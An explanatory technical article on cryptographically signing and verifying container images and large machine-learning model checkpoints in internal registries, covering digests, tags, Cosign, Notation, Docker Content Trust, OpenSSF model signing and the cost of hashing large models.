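# Signing and verifying models and container images in internal registries, and why many organisations skip it

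## What are model and container registries, and what does a signature protect?

Software signing attaches proof of origin to a program or file. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature, a short string of data, from the exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this publisher approved these contents and that nobody has changed them since. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) traces the practice to operating systems, where Microsoft announced a signing scheme for Windows programs in June 1996.

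Much of the software that organisations run comes as container images, and some of it consists of machine-learning models. Organisations keep both in registries, which are servers that store ready-to-run files and deliver them to other machines. An artifact is an image or model stored in a registry. Only one organisation's people and systems can reach an internal registry. Most published evidence about signing comes from public registries such as Docker Hub, because anyone can inspect them, while few outsiders see inside internal ones.

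### Images, checkpoints and the path to production

A container image packages an application with the software it depends on, so it runs the same way on different machines. Chainguard's *What is the Open Container Initiative?* lists an image's parts: filesystem layers, which hold the files; a configuration, which includes the command that starts the application; and a manifest, which links the layers and configuration.

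A model checkpoint is the saved state of a trained model. Most of it is weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A configuration file describes the network's structure, and a tokenizer converts text into the integers the network takes as input. Many checkpoints also include code, such as a template that arranges a user's message before the model receives it. The small files matter as much as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, a 2026 paper on open model hubs, describes an attack through templates and metadata that publishers often leave out when they sign a model.

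Suppose a company has one internal registry. It holds a container image called "ranker:prod", which runs a service that orders search results, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up 140 GB.

A build system compiles the source code, packs the result into an image and pushes (uploads) it to the registry. The company runs its containers on Kubernetes, the system commonly used for this, and each machine that needs the ranker pulls (downloads) the image before starting it. For the model, a training cluster writes the checkpoint, a copy job moves it into the registry, and servers with graphics processors load it from there. One team trains the model and another deploys it, which OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, describes as the general case for large pretrained models. The deploying team did not watch the training, so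 it has to either trust the files or check them.

Real paths are often longer. Kalu and Davis describe companies that route downloads through caches and mirrors, and others that carry files on removable media into networks with no outside connection. The contents could change at each extra stop.

### Digests and tags

A hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length. The usual one, SHA-256, returns 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It is collision-resistant, meaning nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output.

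The Open Container Initiative, or OCI, publishes the common standards for images and registries. Its image specification builds a digest by putting the name of the hash function in front of the hash. For content C and hash function H:

digest(C) = "sha256:" + hex(H(C))

A machine checks a download by computing the digest of the bytes it received and comparing it with the expected digest. If even one of the 1.12 trillion bits in the language model's weights differs, the comparison fails.

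A manifest lists the parts of an artifact with the digest of each, and since the manifest is itself a file, it has a digest too. If someone alters a layer of the ranker image, the layer's digest no longer matches the one in the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to match, the manifest's own digest changes. A machine that starts with the right manifest digest can therefore use that one short string to check gigabytes of content from a server it does not trust. The specification recommends this check for untrusted sources but does not require it.

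A tag is a readable name that points to a digest. In "ranker:prod" the tag is "prod", and anyone with push permission can usually point it at a different digest. On Monday, say, it points to sha256:3fa1…, the build the team tested. On Thursday somebody pushes another build under the same tag, which now points to sha256:b07c…. The deployment file still reads "ranker:prod".

According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Images*, a machine given a tag other than "latest" will by default pull an image only if it does not already have a copy. Machines that ran the ranker on Monday therefore keep the old program, while a machine that joins on Friday gets the new one under the same name, and no error message appears. If the deployment file had named the image as ranker@sha256:3fa1…, Thursday's push would not have changed what any machine ran. The new build has a different digest, so if a registry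 served it in answer to a request for the old one, the comparison would fail.

Tags mostly move for good reasons. IBM's *Digests versus image tags* gives the example of redis:3, a tag for a widely used database, which once pointed to version 3.2.10 and later to 3.2.11. But an attacker can move tags too. On 22 April 2026 someone logged in to Docker Hub with valid credentials belonging to the security company Checkmarx and overwrote five existing tags of its scanner, KICS, including the version number v2.1.20. The replacement still scanned files, but it also sent the results, which often contain passwords, to the attacker. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the company began its own review about half an hour after the push. Docker told users to name the image by digest from then on and to clear their caches and mirrors, because a clean pull does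 not remove a bad copy that an internal server has already stored.

### Keys, signatures and attestations

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the private one. Signing combines the private key with a digest D to produce a signature:

signature = Sign(private key, D)

Verify(public key, D, signature) = true or false

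Without the private key, an attacker cannot feasibly make a signature that passes the second step. Changing the artifact changes D, so the old signature is not valid for the new content. The verifier must also confirm that D is the digest of the content it is about to use, and that the public key belongs to a signer the organisation has approved for this artifact, since a stranger can also produce a valid signature.

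An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for instance that a certain build system made it from a certain version of the source code. A statement like this is one form of provenance, which is evidence of where an artifact came from and how it was made. Provenance helped expose the KICS attack by showing that the image came from a day-old source repository that did not belong to Checkmarx. Images and models have different signing formats, but both use digests and key pairs.

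### Who could replace an artifact

An outsider with a stolen push credential can do to "ranker:prod" what the KICS attacker did on Docker Hub. Outsiders can reach internal registries too. In 2024 researchers at the security company Wiz, starting as ordinary customers of SAP's AI service, found a server on the service's internal network that required no login and held credentials for SAP's internal container registry. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that an intruder could use these credentials to read and modify the registry's images. SAP fixed the flaws, and no customer data was compromised.

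An insider doesn't have to steal anything, because any engineer with permission to push can move the "prod" tag, by mistake or on purpose. Kalu and Davis count insiders among the risks of internal mirrors.

A compromised build system can turn good source code into a bad image before it reaches the registry. The image then arrives through the proper channel and under the proper account. In the best-known case, intruders used a build server at the software vendor SolarWinds to plant a backdoor in its product. For the language model, the equivalent is a tampered training cluster, or a tampered job that converts the weights from one file format to another.

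A registry administrator can bypass push permissions and change stored files or tags directly, and outsiders sometimes gain much the same power. In November 2026, Red Hat disclosed a flaw in Quay, a registry that organisations can run themselves. The flaw let an attacker add a key to the list of keys Quay trusts to authorise pushes and pulls, and then overwrite images in every repository. The attacker did not need an account if anonymous access was on, which is the default. Internal registries were also exposed to anyone untrusted who could reach them, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw* (2026). Red Hat has released fixed versions.

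A faulty copy job can make servers load something other than what the training team released, just as an attack can. A 140 GB transfer can break off partway, or a script can copy last month's checkpoint instead of this month's.

### What each safeguard establishes

In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) writes that engineers keep asking him what a signature would add, since they already encrypt the connection to the registry, the registry already hashes its files, and their own configuration already pins the hash. He concedes that on an ordinary day a signature adds very little that they can see.

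An encrypted connection confirms that a machine has reached the right server and that nobody altered the data on the way. It doesn't show whether somebody changed the file before it was sent. If somebody overwrote a model in the registry an hour ago, the machine will download the replacement over the same secure connection.

A checksum is a hash that a publisher or registry provides alongside a file so that users can detect accidental damage. It does not identify who made the file, and anyone who can replace the file can usually replace the checksum too.

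A pinned digest is stronger because the user of the artifact recorded it earlier and keeps it outside the registry, so they can detect any later change to the artifact there. Nesbitt points out that the pin shows only that the content has not changed since somebody recorded the digest, and the content may have been wrong from the start. Every release of the ranker also has a new digest, which somebody must get by a route that an attacker does not control and then decide whether it is right.

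A signature supplies that missing step. The public key can stay the same from one release to the next, so a machine can accept a digest it has never seen before if an approved signer has signed it. This works whether the artifact came from the registry, a mirror or a disk. Kalu and Davis base their case for signing on this portability, but they grant that signatures can be redundant for downloads that stay within one well-secured registry.

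The table shows which changes to the company's registry three of these safeguards would expose, assuming its machines refuse to run anything that fails the check. It omits the encrypted connection, which would expose none of them.

| Change to the artifact | Would a checksum in the registry expose it? | Would a pinned digest? | Would a signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider overwrites it with a stolen push credential | No | Yes | Yes, unless the outsider can also sign |
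| An insider pushes a replacement | No | Yes, unless the insider can edit the pin | Yes, unless the insider can also sign |
| The build system adds malicious code | No | No, the team pins the bad build | No, if the build system does the signing |
| A registry administrator swaps the content | No | Yes | Yes for new content, no for an older signed version |
| A copy job damages the file | Yes, if the checksum came from the source | Yes | Yes |
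| A copy job delivers an old version | No | Yes | No, if the old version has a valid signature |

A pinned digest does better than a signature in two of the rows because it admits exactly one version, while a signature admits everything the signer ever approved. The two work well together because the signature helps the team decide which digest to pin.

A signature shows an image's origin and integrity, but not whether the image is free of flaws. *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (Davison, 2026) reports an analysis with Kaspersky's scanning software in which only one in ten of the public images examined was fully up to date. Publishers could still validly sign all of those images.

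A signature also does not show that the signer's systems were secure. In June 2026 attackers hijacked a build pipeline and published 32 malicious packages under Red Hat's name on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) notes that the packages carried valid attestations. The attestations correctly recorded which pipeline had produced the packages, but the attackers controlled that pipeline.

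The gap is wider for a model, because much of what can go wrong happens during training. If somebody poisons the training data, the training team will sign the resulting weights in good faith. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the lack of an efficient cryptographic link between training data and finished model as an open problem. A model trained on clean data can also state falsehoods or comply with a harmful request. Only testing can reveal that, and a signature then lets each server confirm that it has loaded the same 140 GB that the team tested.

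## How is a container image signed?

A signing tool builds a short text containing the digest of the image's manifest, signs that text rather than the whole image, and stores the result in the registry beside the image. Docker recommends two open-source tools for this, Cosign from the Sigstore project and Notation from the Notary Project. Both work the same way with public and internal registries.

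### Signing "ranker:prod" step by step

Suppose the company's build system has just pushed Monday's build of the ranker, so the tag "prod" points to sha256:3fa1…. A job in the build system then signs that image with Cosign.

The signing job needs the digest that the tag points to. Cosign can look it up, but if somebody moves the tag between the push and the signing, Cosign will sign the wrong build. Sigstore's *cosign sign* help page therefore tells users to supply the digest themselves. In GitLab's *Tutorial* on signing in a build pipeline, the job reads the digest of the image it has just pushed and uses it for signing.

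Next, Cosign builds the payload, which is the text it will sign. A bare digest would have been enough, but according to Sigstore's *Cosign Image Signatures* (2021) the developers wanted room for extra information. In Cosign 3, the current major version, the payload amounts to this:

subject: ranker, sha256:3fa1…
type: cosign/sign/v1
content: empty

This layout follows in-toto, a common format for attestations, so a Cosign signature is now an attestation too (Steindler, 2026, *Updating cosign signing docs*). Older versions of Cosign used a layout called simple signing, which held the repository's name, the digest and an optional part for the signer's own notes. Notation's payload contains the manifest's media type, digest and size.

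The private key then signs the payload. If D is the manifest's digest:

signature = Sign(private key, payload(D))

With Cosign's usual type of key, the signature is only about 70 bytes long, but because it covers D, it covers the whole image.

Cosign uploads the signature as a separate small object, because adding it to the manifest would change D. The only difficulty is finding that object again. Before version 3, Cosign by default stored it under a tag made from the image's digest, "sha256-3fa1….sig". Every registry supports tags, but Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format*, which documents a build tool that signs images, lists drawbacks: signature tags sit among the tags of real images, and all of an image's attestations share one object, which the tool must rewrite to add another. If two jobs rewrite that object at once, one job's entry can disappear.

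Cosign 3 instead uses referrers, a feature of version 1.1 of the OCI standards. A referrer is a manifest whose "subject" field contains the digest of another manifest. A client can query the registry for every manifest whose subject is sha256:3fa1…, and the registry returns a list of signatures and attestations. Each has its own digest, and adding one doesn't change the others.

Older registries cannot produce this list. According to Sigstore's *Cosign Bundle Specification*, the client then maintains it under a tag, which brings back the risk of lost entries. Tekton's tool does this automatically. Sigstore's draft documentation page *OCI and Referrers* instead tells users of such registries to return to Cosign's old format, so a company with an older registry should test what its version of Cosign does. Tekton also warns that some registries accept a referrer and then fail to return it.

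The subject field only helps a client find the signature. Anyone with push permission can attach a genuine signature to the wrong image, so a verifier must compare the image's digest with the one in the signed payload.

### One tag for several processor types

If the company runs the ranker on both Intel and Arm servers, it needs two images. The tag then points to an index, a manifest that lists one image manifest for each processor type:

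index = {Intel: D1, Arm: D2}

By default, Cosign signs the digest of the index. A machine that starts from the index can rely on that signature for either image, because the index contains both digests. But a deployment file may refer to the Arm image directly by D2, and a verifier that looks for a signature on D2 will find none. Cosign's "recursive" option solves this by signing the index and each image in it. An example in Notary Project's *Announcing Notation v2.0 alpha* shows that Notation can also sign an index.

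### Cosign with a key in a key service

Cosign can create a key pair and keep the private key in a file encrypted with a passphrase. The build job then needs the file and the passphrase, and anyone who copies both can sign as the company from anywhere.

A key service avoids this by never releasing the private key and signing on request for permitted accounts. Sigstore's *Signing Containers* gives commands for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services, and for Vault and OpenBao, which a company can run on its own machines.

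For the ranker, a security engineer creates a key pair in the service and allows only the build system's account to sign with it. The engineer copies the public key to the machines that will verify the ranker. After each build, the job gives Cosign the image's digest and the key's address in the service. Cosign builds the payload and sends its hash to the service, which returns a signature. Cosign then uploads the signature to the registry.

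An intruder who takes over the build job can request signatures while the access lasts, but can't copy the key. The company can stop the intruder by withdrawing the account's permission to sign, without replacing the public key on every verifier. It still has to deal with anything the intruder signed before then, because those signatures remain valid.

By default, Cosign also records each signature in Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log, an append-only record of signing events. The entry contains a hash, the signature and the public key. A company that doesn't want its internal releases in a public log can turn this off, but since version 2, Cosign's verification command has rejected valid signatures that lack a log entry, even those made with an ordinary key. The "insecure-ignore-tlog" option removes this requirement. Despite the name, Cosign still checks the signature against the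 public key.

### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Keyless signing uses a new key for each signature and then throws it away, so the company has no long-lived key to guard. Verifiers accept an identity, such as "the pipeline that builds the ranker", instead of a particular public key.

Sigstore describes the default procedure, which for the ranker works like this:

1. The build job requests an identity token from a login service. The token is a signed statement of which pipeline is running. A person can also sign, by logging in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
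2. Cosign creates a key pair.
3. Cosign sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that this public key belongs to this pipeline. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
5. Cosign signs the payload and discards the private key.
6. Cosign sends the signature, the certificate and a hash of the signed data to Rekor, which adds them to the log and returns a proof of the entry.
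7. Cosign packs the signature, certificate and proof into one file, called a bundle, and uploads it to the registry.

Suppose the certificate is valid on Monday from 14:00 to 14:10 and the job signs at 14:02. On Friday a server is about to start the ranker, long after the certificate has expired. The verifier doesn't need the certificate to be valid on Friday. It needs evidence that the signature already existed on Monday, within the ten minutes:

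certificate start ≤ signing time ≤ certificate end

If somebody recovers the discarded key on Wednesday, it is useless, because an honest clock will not give a new signature Monday's time.

The scheme therefore depends on the clock. In the first version of Rekor, the log server supplies the time. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, that time is not part of the append-only data, so it could change without detection. Rekor's second version, which Sigstore released in 2025 to run alongside the first, leaves the time to a separate timestamp authority, which signs it. Sigstore recommends that the authority stamp the signature rather than the image, since the verifier needs to know when somebody signed. A company can use an outside authority or run its own.

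Sigstore plans to replace the public log periodically and freeze the old one. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* therefore advises users to keep each proof with its signature instead of fetching it later. Because the bundle does this, verification can work offline. A server that already has Sigstore's trust root (the certificates and keys that a verifier accepts without further proof) can check the ranker on Friday even if Fulcio and Rekor are down.

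The log also helps the company detect misuse. If an attacker steals a login token and obtains a certificate in the name of the ranker's pipeline, verifiers will by default reject the attacker's signature unless it is in the log. Once the signature is logged, the company can see that its pipeline did not make it, but only if somebody monitors the log. Sigstore's *Security model* makes this monitoring a condition of long-term trust in the log.

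The public log is also a drawback for an internal registry, because each certificate contains the signer's email address or the pipeline's name, and nobody can remove an entry later. Even though outsiders can't download the ranker, they can learn that the project exists and how often the company signs a build. A company can avoid this by running its own Fulcio, Rekor and timestamp authority, but then it has three more services to maintain.

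### Notation with an organisation's own certificates

Many organisations already run a certificate authority for their internal websites and staff laptops. Notation lets them use one for images too.

The company's authority issues a signing certificate to the ranker team, valid for perhaps a year. The private key can stay in a key service, which Notation reaches through a plugin, as Goudarzi, Rolland and Tofighi Shirazi explain in a security audit of the tool. Notation builds the payload, adds details such as the signing time, and has the service sign both. Notary Project's *signature specification* defines the result as an envelope:

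e = {m, v, u, s}

Here m is the payload, v is the set of signed details, u is the set of unsigned details, and s is the signature over m and v. Notation stores the envelope in the registry and links it to the image through a subject field, as Cosign 3 does.

A verifier starts with the certificate authority's root certificate. It follows the chain from the root to the ranker team's certificate and checks the signature with the public key in that certificate. When another team starts signing, the authority issues it a certificate, and verifiers don't need a new key. The company's verification policy specifies which team may sign which image.

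A one-year certificate can expire while the image is still in use. Like Sigstore, Notation handles this with a timestamp that shows the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The timestamp goes into u, because the timestamp authority can only stamp a signature that already exists.

If somebody steals the private key, the company's certificate authority adds the certificate to a revocation list, because the certificate won't expire within ten minutes. Verifiers check the list before they accept a signature. Notation added support for these lists in version 1.3, according to CNCF's *Notary Project announces Notation v1.3.0 and tspclient-go v1.0.0* (2025).

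Notation has no public log, so signing an image doesn't make internal names public. It also means that if an intruder signs with the team's key, the only traces are in the registry and the key service's records.

### Current versions and automatic signing

Cosign 3, released in October 2025, made bundles and referrers the default. Version 4 will remove the old functionality, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. Arch Linux's *cosign 3.1.3-1* (2026) lists version 3.1.3 as the current package in September 2026. The 3.1 releases can verify both the old and new formats and try to detect which one an image uses.

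Software that checks signatures also has to support the new format. Kyverno, an admission controller that can refuse unsigned images on Kubernetes, has an older type of policy that looks for the ".sig" tag. If the ranker's build job switches to the new format, that policy will no longer find the signature. Tekton tells its users to move to Kyverno's newer policy type.

Notation's stable releases have changed less. Debian's *News for package golang-github-notaryproject-notation* lists version 1.3.2 in July 2026. Notary Project's *notaryproject/notation v2.0.0-alpha.1* describes an early test release of version 2 that stores signatures as referrers by default.

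Amazon's registry, ECR, can now sign images without any signing tool in the build. AWS's *Amazon ECR now supports managed container image signing* announced the feature on 21 November 2025. An administrator writes up to ten rules, each of which applies a signing profile to repositories whose names match a pattern. When somebody pushes an image to a matching repository, ECR calls AWS Signer, which holds the key and certificate and returns a signature in Notation's format. AWS's *Streamline container image signatures with Amazon ECR managed signing* gives the default validity of a signature as 135 months, or more than 11 years.

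ECR signs under the identity of whoever pushed the image, and that account needs permission both to push and to sign. The signature therefore shows that an authorised account pushed the image, but not that anyone tested or reviewed it. An outsider who steals the build account's credential can push a replacement for the ranker, and ECR will sign it. To protect against a stolen push credential, a company needs a separate signing step under a different account.

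Automatic signing on AWS does not include verification, which customers set up separately. On Azure, Microsoft directs customers to sign images themselves with Notation, for example in their build pipelines, using keys in its Key Vault service.

### Docker Content Trust

Cosign and Notation replaced Docker Content Trust, an older system that Docker introduced in 2015 and that protected tags as well as digests. The Docker client checked signatures only if the user set the variable DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST to 1. It then refused any tag without a signature, but still accepted an image requested by digest.

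Content Trust was built on The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates safely even when an attacker controls the download server. Notary v1, the program that implemented TUF, ran on a server beside the registry and kept a signed list of tags and digests for each repository.

Docker describes several kinds of key. The publisher keeps a root key offline, and it establishes which other keys are valid for the repository. Tagging keys sign the list of tags. The server holds a timestamp key, with which it regularly signs a short statement of which list is the latest. The difference from a simple signature lies in what the keys sign:

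Cosign: D
Content Trust: prod → D, with a version number and an expiry date

Suppose the company released a build of the ranker with a security flaw in March and has since fixed the flaw. An intruder with a stolen push credential moves the "prod" tag back to the March build. That build still has a valid Cosign signature, so a verifier that checks only for an approved signer will accept it. Under Content Trust, the client takes the digest from the signed list, which the intruder can't alter without a tagging key.

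The intruder might try to serve the entire list from March, since all its signatures are genuine. The client would reject that list if it had already received a later version. A new client has received no other version, but it would detect that the timestamp had expired. The same check exposes a server that withholds updates.

With signed tags, the publisher could also push unsigned test builds as "prod" all day, and clients with Content Trust on would keep receiving the last signed build.

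Cosign can imitate part of this. A signer can add the annotation "tag=prod" to the payload, and a verifier can require it. But the March build has the same annotation and a signature that is still valid, so it also passes the check. Sigstore's *Signing Other Types* suggests adding a timestamp to the annotation, but the company must still decide when a signature is too old.

In March 2026 Steindler proposed deleting tag signing from Sigstore's documentation, saying "the use case doesn't make a lot of sense to me". Steindler prefers a release attestation, which links the name of a release to its digests. This works well for a fixed version number, but with a moving tag such as "prod" the verifier still has to find out which release is current.

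Content Trust's design made it hard to maintain. A publisher who lost the root key could not recover it. The Docker client also stored certificates and never refreshed them, which made replacing a certificate impractical, as Docker (2025) explained when it announced the system's retirement. The oldest certificates for its Official Images, a set of widely used public images, were due to start expiring on 8 August 2025. Downloads would then fail for users who had turned on Content Trust, so Docker told them to turn it off. By then few downloads from Docker Hub relied on it, and nobody was actively maintaining Notary v1.

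Docker scheduled four-hour outages for July and August 2026 so that anyone who still depended on the service would notice. Signing was to go down first and verification a few weeks later. The server is due to shut down permanently on 8 December 2026. Docker can't supply replacement signatures for other publishers, who have to sign again with Cosign or Notation. It recommends pinning images by digest to guard against moved tags. Azure's registry will drop Content Trust on 31 March 2028. An organisation with its own Notary server can keep using it after those dates, but the software is no longer maintained.

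The table compares the designs, including private Sigstore services and Amazon's automatic signing.

| Design | Who holds the private key? | What must be online? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosign with a key service | The key service, for the organisation | To sign: the key service and, by default, Rekor. To verify: only the registry | By default, a hash, the signature and the public key. Nothing if logging is off |
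| Keyless signing, public Sigstore | The build job, until it has signed | To sign: the login service, Fulcio, Rekor and usually a timestamp authority. To verify: only the registry, once the verifier has the trust root | The signer's email address or pipeline name, a hash, the signature and the certificate |
| Keyless signing, private Sigstore | The build job, until it has signed | The same services, run by the organisation | Nothing |
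| Notation | The organisation, often in a key service | To sign: the key service and any timestamp authority. To verify: the registry and any revocation list | Nothing in a public log |
| Amazon ECR managed signing | AWS | To sign: ECR and AWS Signer. To verify: ECR and AWS's revocation service | Nothing in a public log |
| Docker Content Trust | The publisher holds the root and tagging keys, and the server holds the timestamp key | The Notary server, both to sign and to verify | Tags, digests and signers' names for public repositories. Nothing for an internal server |

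## How is a machine-learning model signed?

A container image comes with a manifest, so a signing tool needs only the manifest's digest. A model usually arrives as a folder of files with no record of which ones belong to it, so the signer has to list them first. OMS (OpenSSF Model Signing) is an open format for that list. Most public material about OMS comes from the companies that developed it and mainly describes public model catalogues, but the same tool works on files in an internal registry.

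### Why models have their own format

The folder for the company's 140 GB language model might contain seven weight files of 20 GB each, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, recommends splitting weights into files of about that size, and in April 2025 it accepted no file above 50 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

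If the training team signed each of the ten files separately, somebody could combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer, and all ten signatures would still be valid. The model would load but produce nonsense, because the tokenizer would convert text into the wrong integers.

The team could also pack everything into one archive and sign that. A server that needs only some of the files would still have to download and check the whole archive, and a one-line change to the configuration would mean hashing 140 GB again. Checking would also be slow, because SHA-256 has to process the pieces of the archive in order. Red Hat says that checking requires loading the whole archive into memory, but a hash function can read a file piece by piece.

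Models also come in many file formats, and a hub may offer the same model in several. Safetensors files contain only the weights and a description of them. Pickle, an older Python format, can run code when a program opens the file, and Google (2025) warns that attackers can exploit model formats in this way. If the signature were part of the model file, every format would have to change to hold it. OMS avoids this by putting the signature in a separate file.

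Models are also often stored differently from container images. Cosign and Notation are designed for container registries, but many teams keep models in a file bucket, a Git repository or an experiment tracker (a tool that records training runs and their results). A bucket has no manifests or referrers, but an OMS signature does not need them because it is just another file in the bucket.

### OMS step by step

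A working group at OpenSSF, with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 of its model-signing library in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standard that other tools can implement.

For the language model, signing works like this:

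1. The tool computes the SHA-256 digest of every file in the folder. It can also split large files into pieces of 1 GB and hash several pieces at once.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest.
3. It wraps the manifest in an in-toto statement, the format that Cosign 3 also uses. The statement includes a root digest, which identifies the whole model by one value.
4. The private key signs the statement, and the tool puts the statement and signature in one envelope.
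5. The tool saves the envelope in a Sigstore bundle. By default the file's name is "model.sig".

Stripped of its technical fields, the signed statement might look like this:

```
model: language-model, root digest 91e4…
method: SHA-256 over whole files
left out: .git

chat_template.jinja      e81b…
config.json              5d20…
tokenizer.json           0c97…
weights-1.safetensors    a4f3…
…
weights-7.safetensors    7be6…
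```

A model can be signed with an ordinary key, a key certified by the company's own certificate authority, or a key held in a hardware device. The default is keyless signing through the public Sigstore services, which puts the name of the signer or pipeline in a public log. Version 1.1 of the model-signing library added support for private Sigstore services. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite as systems whose jobs can sign under their own identity without a person logging in. A company that trains on its own cluster may find a certificate or hardware key simpler.

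To verify the model, a server first checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the result with the signed list:

{(path, digest) on disk} = {(path, digest) in the signed manifest}

Verification fails if a file has changed or is missing. When Red Hat signed a small IBM model, deleted "config.json" and verified the model again, the tool reported a signature mismatch. Renaming a file also makes verification fail, even though its content is the same, because the old path is missing and the new one isn't on the list.

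Verification also fails by default if a file has been added. Since version 1.1, users can tell the tool to ignore files that are not in the manifest. This is convenient when other programs write to the same folder, but it removes the protection against planted files.

A signer can choose to exclude files from the signature. Sigstore's *model_signing* tool skips Git's own files by default, and the example in its documentation also excludes "README.md". The signature records these exclusions, and the verifier applies them automatically. If the training team had excluded the chat template, an attacker could rewrite it and the model would still pass verification.

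According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0 of the command-line tool could print that verification had passed, and return the code for success, after verification had failed. A start-up script that relied on this code would have loaded a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault, but a company should still test its script with a deliberately damaged copy of a model before trusting the script.

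### When to sign, and what else to sign

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises producers to sign a model as soon as it exists, and at the latest when they store it in a registry. If a producer signs only on upload, an insider could alter the weights between training and upload, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI still considers a second signature at publication worthwhile, as evidence that the model went through the proper release process.

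Every derived version needs its own signature. Suppose a job converts the language model from two bytes per parameter to one to fit on cheaper hardware. All the weight files change, so the training team's signature no longer matches. The conversion job should verify the original before it starts and sign its output under its own identity.

CoSAI proposes three stages of maturity for model signing. In the first, an organisation signs its models, and in the second it links each derived model to its source. In the third, it also signs claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. A verifier who trusts the signer can then apply a policy such as "run only models that passed the safety tests". OMS today mostly serves the first stage, with provenance planned for later releases.

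Other teams can use the root digest to refer to the model in later stages. For example, the company's testers could sign an attestation that the model with root digest 91e4… passed their tests. But if they save the attestation in the model's folder, the added file makes the original signature fail. In December 2025 a contributor to the library, ralphbean (2025), proposed leaving attestation files out of the signature by default, so that teams could add claims throughout a model's life.

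### What hashing costs

The signature itself takes milliseconds to make or check. Nearly all the work is hashing, and every verification repeats it in full. At an assumed 2 GB per second, the language model takes:

140 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 70 seconds

If 500 machines each take 70 seconds to check the model at start-up, the checks use 35,000 seconds of machine time, or about 9.7 hours. The checks run at the same time, so they delay the service's start by 70 seconds.

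The speed depends on the machine. Sigstore timed an early version of the library on two machines, one with 48 virtual processors and 200 GB of memory and the other with two processors and 4 GB. The test used Falcon-7B, a public language model of 14 GB. The table multiplies those verification times by ten to estimate times for the company's model.

| Set-up | Time for 14 GB | Speed | Estimate for 140 GB | Estimate for 500 machines |
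|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption above | 7 s | 2 GB/s | 70 s | 9.7 hours |
| 48 processors, no splitting | 11.8 s | 1.2 GB/s | 2 minutes | 16 hours |
| 48 processors, 1 GB pieces in parallel | 1.8 s | 7.8 GB/s | 18 s | 2.5 hours |
| 2 processors, no splitting | 122 s | 0.11 GB/s | 20 minutes | 169 hours |

Sigstore ran each test only once, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that 2 GB per second is too high an estimate for a single stream of hashing and too low for a large server that splits the files. Splitting made no difference on the small machine, which took 123 seconds with the files split.

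The disk may explain part of the gap. The large machine could keep the entire 14 GB in memory after signing it, while the small one had to read most of it from disk again. A server that has just downloaded 140 GB may be in a similar position. The time for a check is roughly:

time = size ÷ min(reading speed, hashing speed)

With 14 pieces to hash, at most 14 of the 48 processors had work. A 140 GB model would keep all 48 busy, so hashing could run at a higher rate than in the table, but only if the disk could supply the data fast enough. On a disk that reads 3 GB per second, checking the model takes at least 47 seconds, however many processors the server has.

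The number of checks also matters. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a check on upload and whenever somebody uses the model as the starting point for another. A company that follows all this advice hashes the same 140 GB several times between training and use. Another minute at start-up hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters more for a service that adds machines whenever traffic rises, because users wait while the new machines start.

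### Hashing on graphics processors

Graphics processors can hash many pieces of a model at once, and a model server already has them. Two designs from October 2025 use them to verify models.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory. This suits servers that copy weights there directly from storage, bypassing the CPU, where ordinary signing tools run. It also checks the copy the model will run from, whereas an earlier check on disk can't detect changes made between the check and loading.

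Sentry uses a Merkle tree, which replaces one long sequential calculation with many short ones. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block separately. Then it joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left digest, right digest)

Every round halves the number of digests until one remains for the whole model. The company's language model would have about 17 million blocks, and a graphics processor can process thousands of them at a time.

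A model's layers are usually scattered across the graphics processor's memory, so Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. Copying all the layers into one continuous block first was simple but doubled the memory needed. Hashing each layer separately was usually slowest, but it produces a digest per layer, which helps when a team retrains only some of the layers. For most models, the best method was to hash the layers in place, using a table of their addresses. This took only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested.

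The baseline, Sigstore's ordinary hashing on a 64-core processor, took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL's 8.6 GB. The best method was 11 to 269 times faster. The 269-fold gain was for SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the gain reached 30 times on the workstation graphics card used in the main tests and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre card.

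An organisation that already uses OMS should expect a smaller speedup, because the baseline hashed the model as one stream. Splitting files across processors had already made Sigstore's own test more than six times faster. GPT2-XL is also small by current standards. The company's model is 16 times larger and would not fit on the 48 GB workstation card, so several cards would have to share the work.

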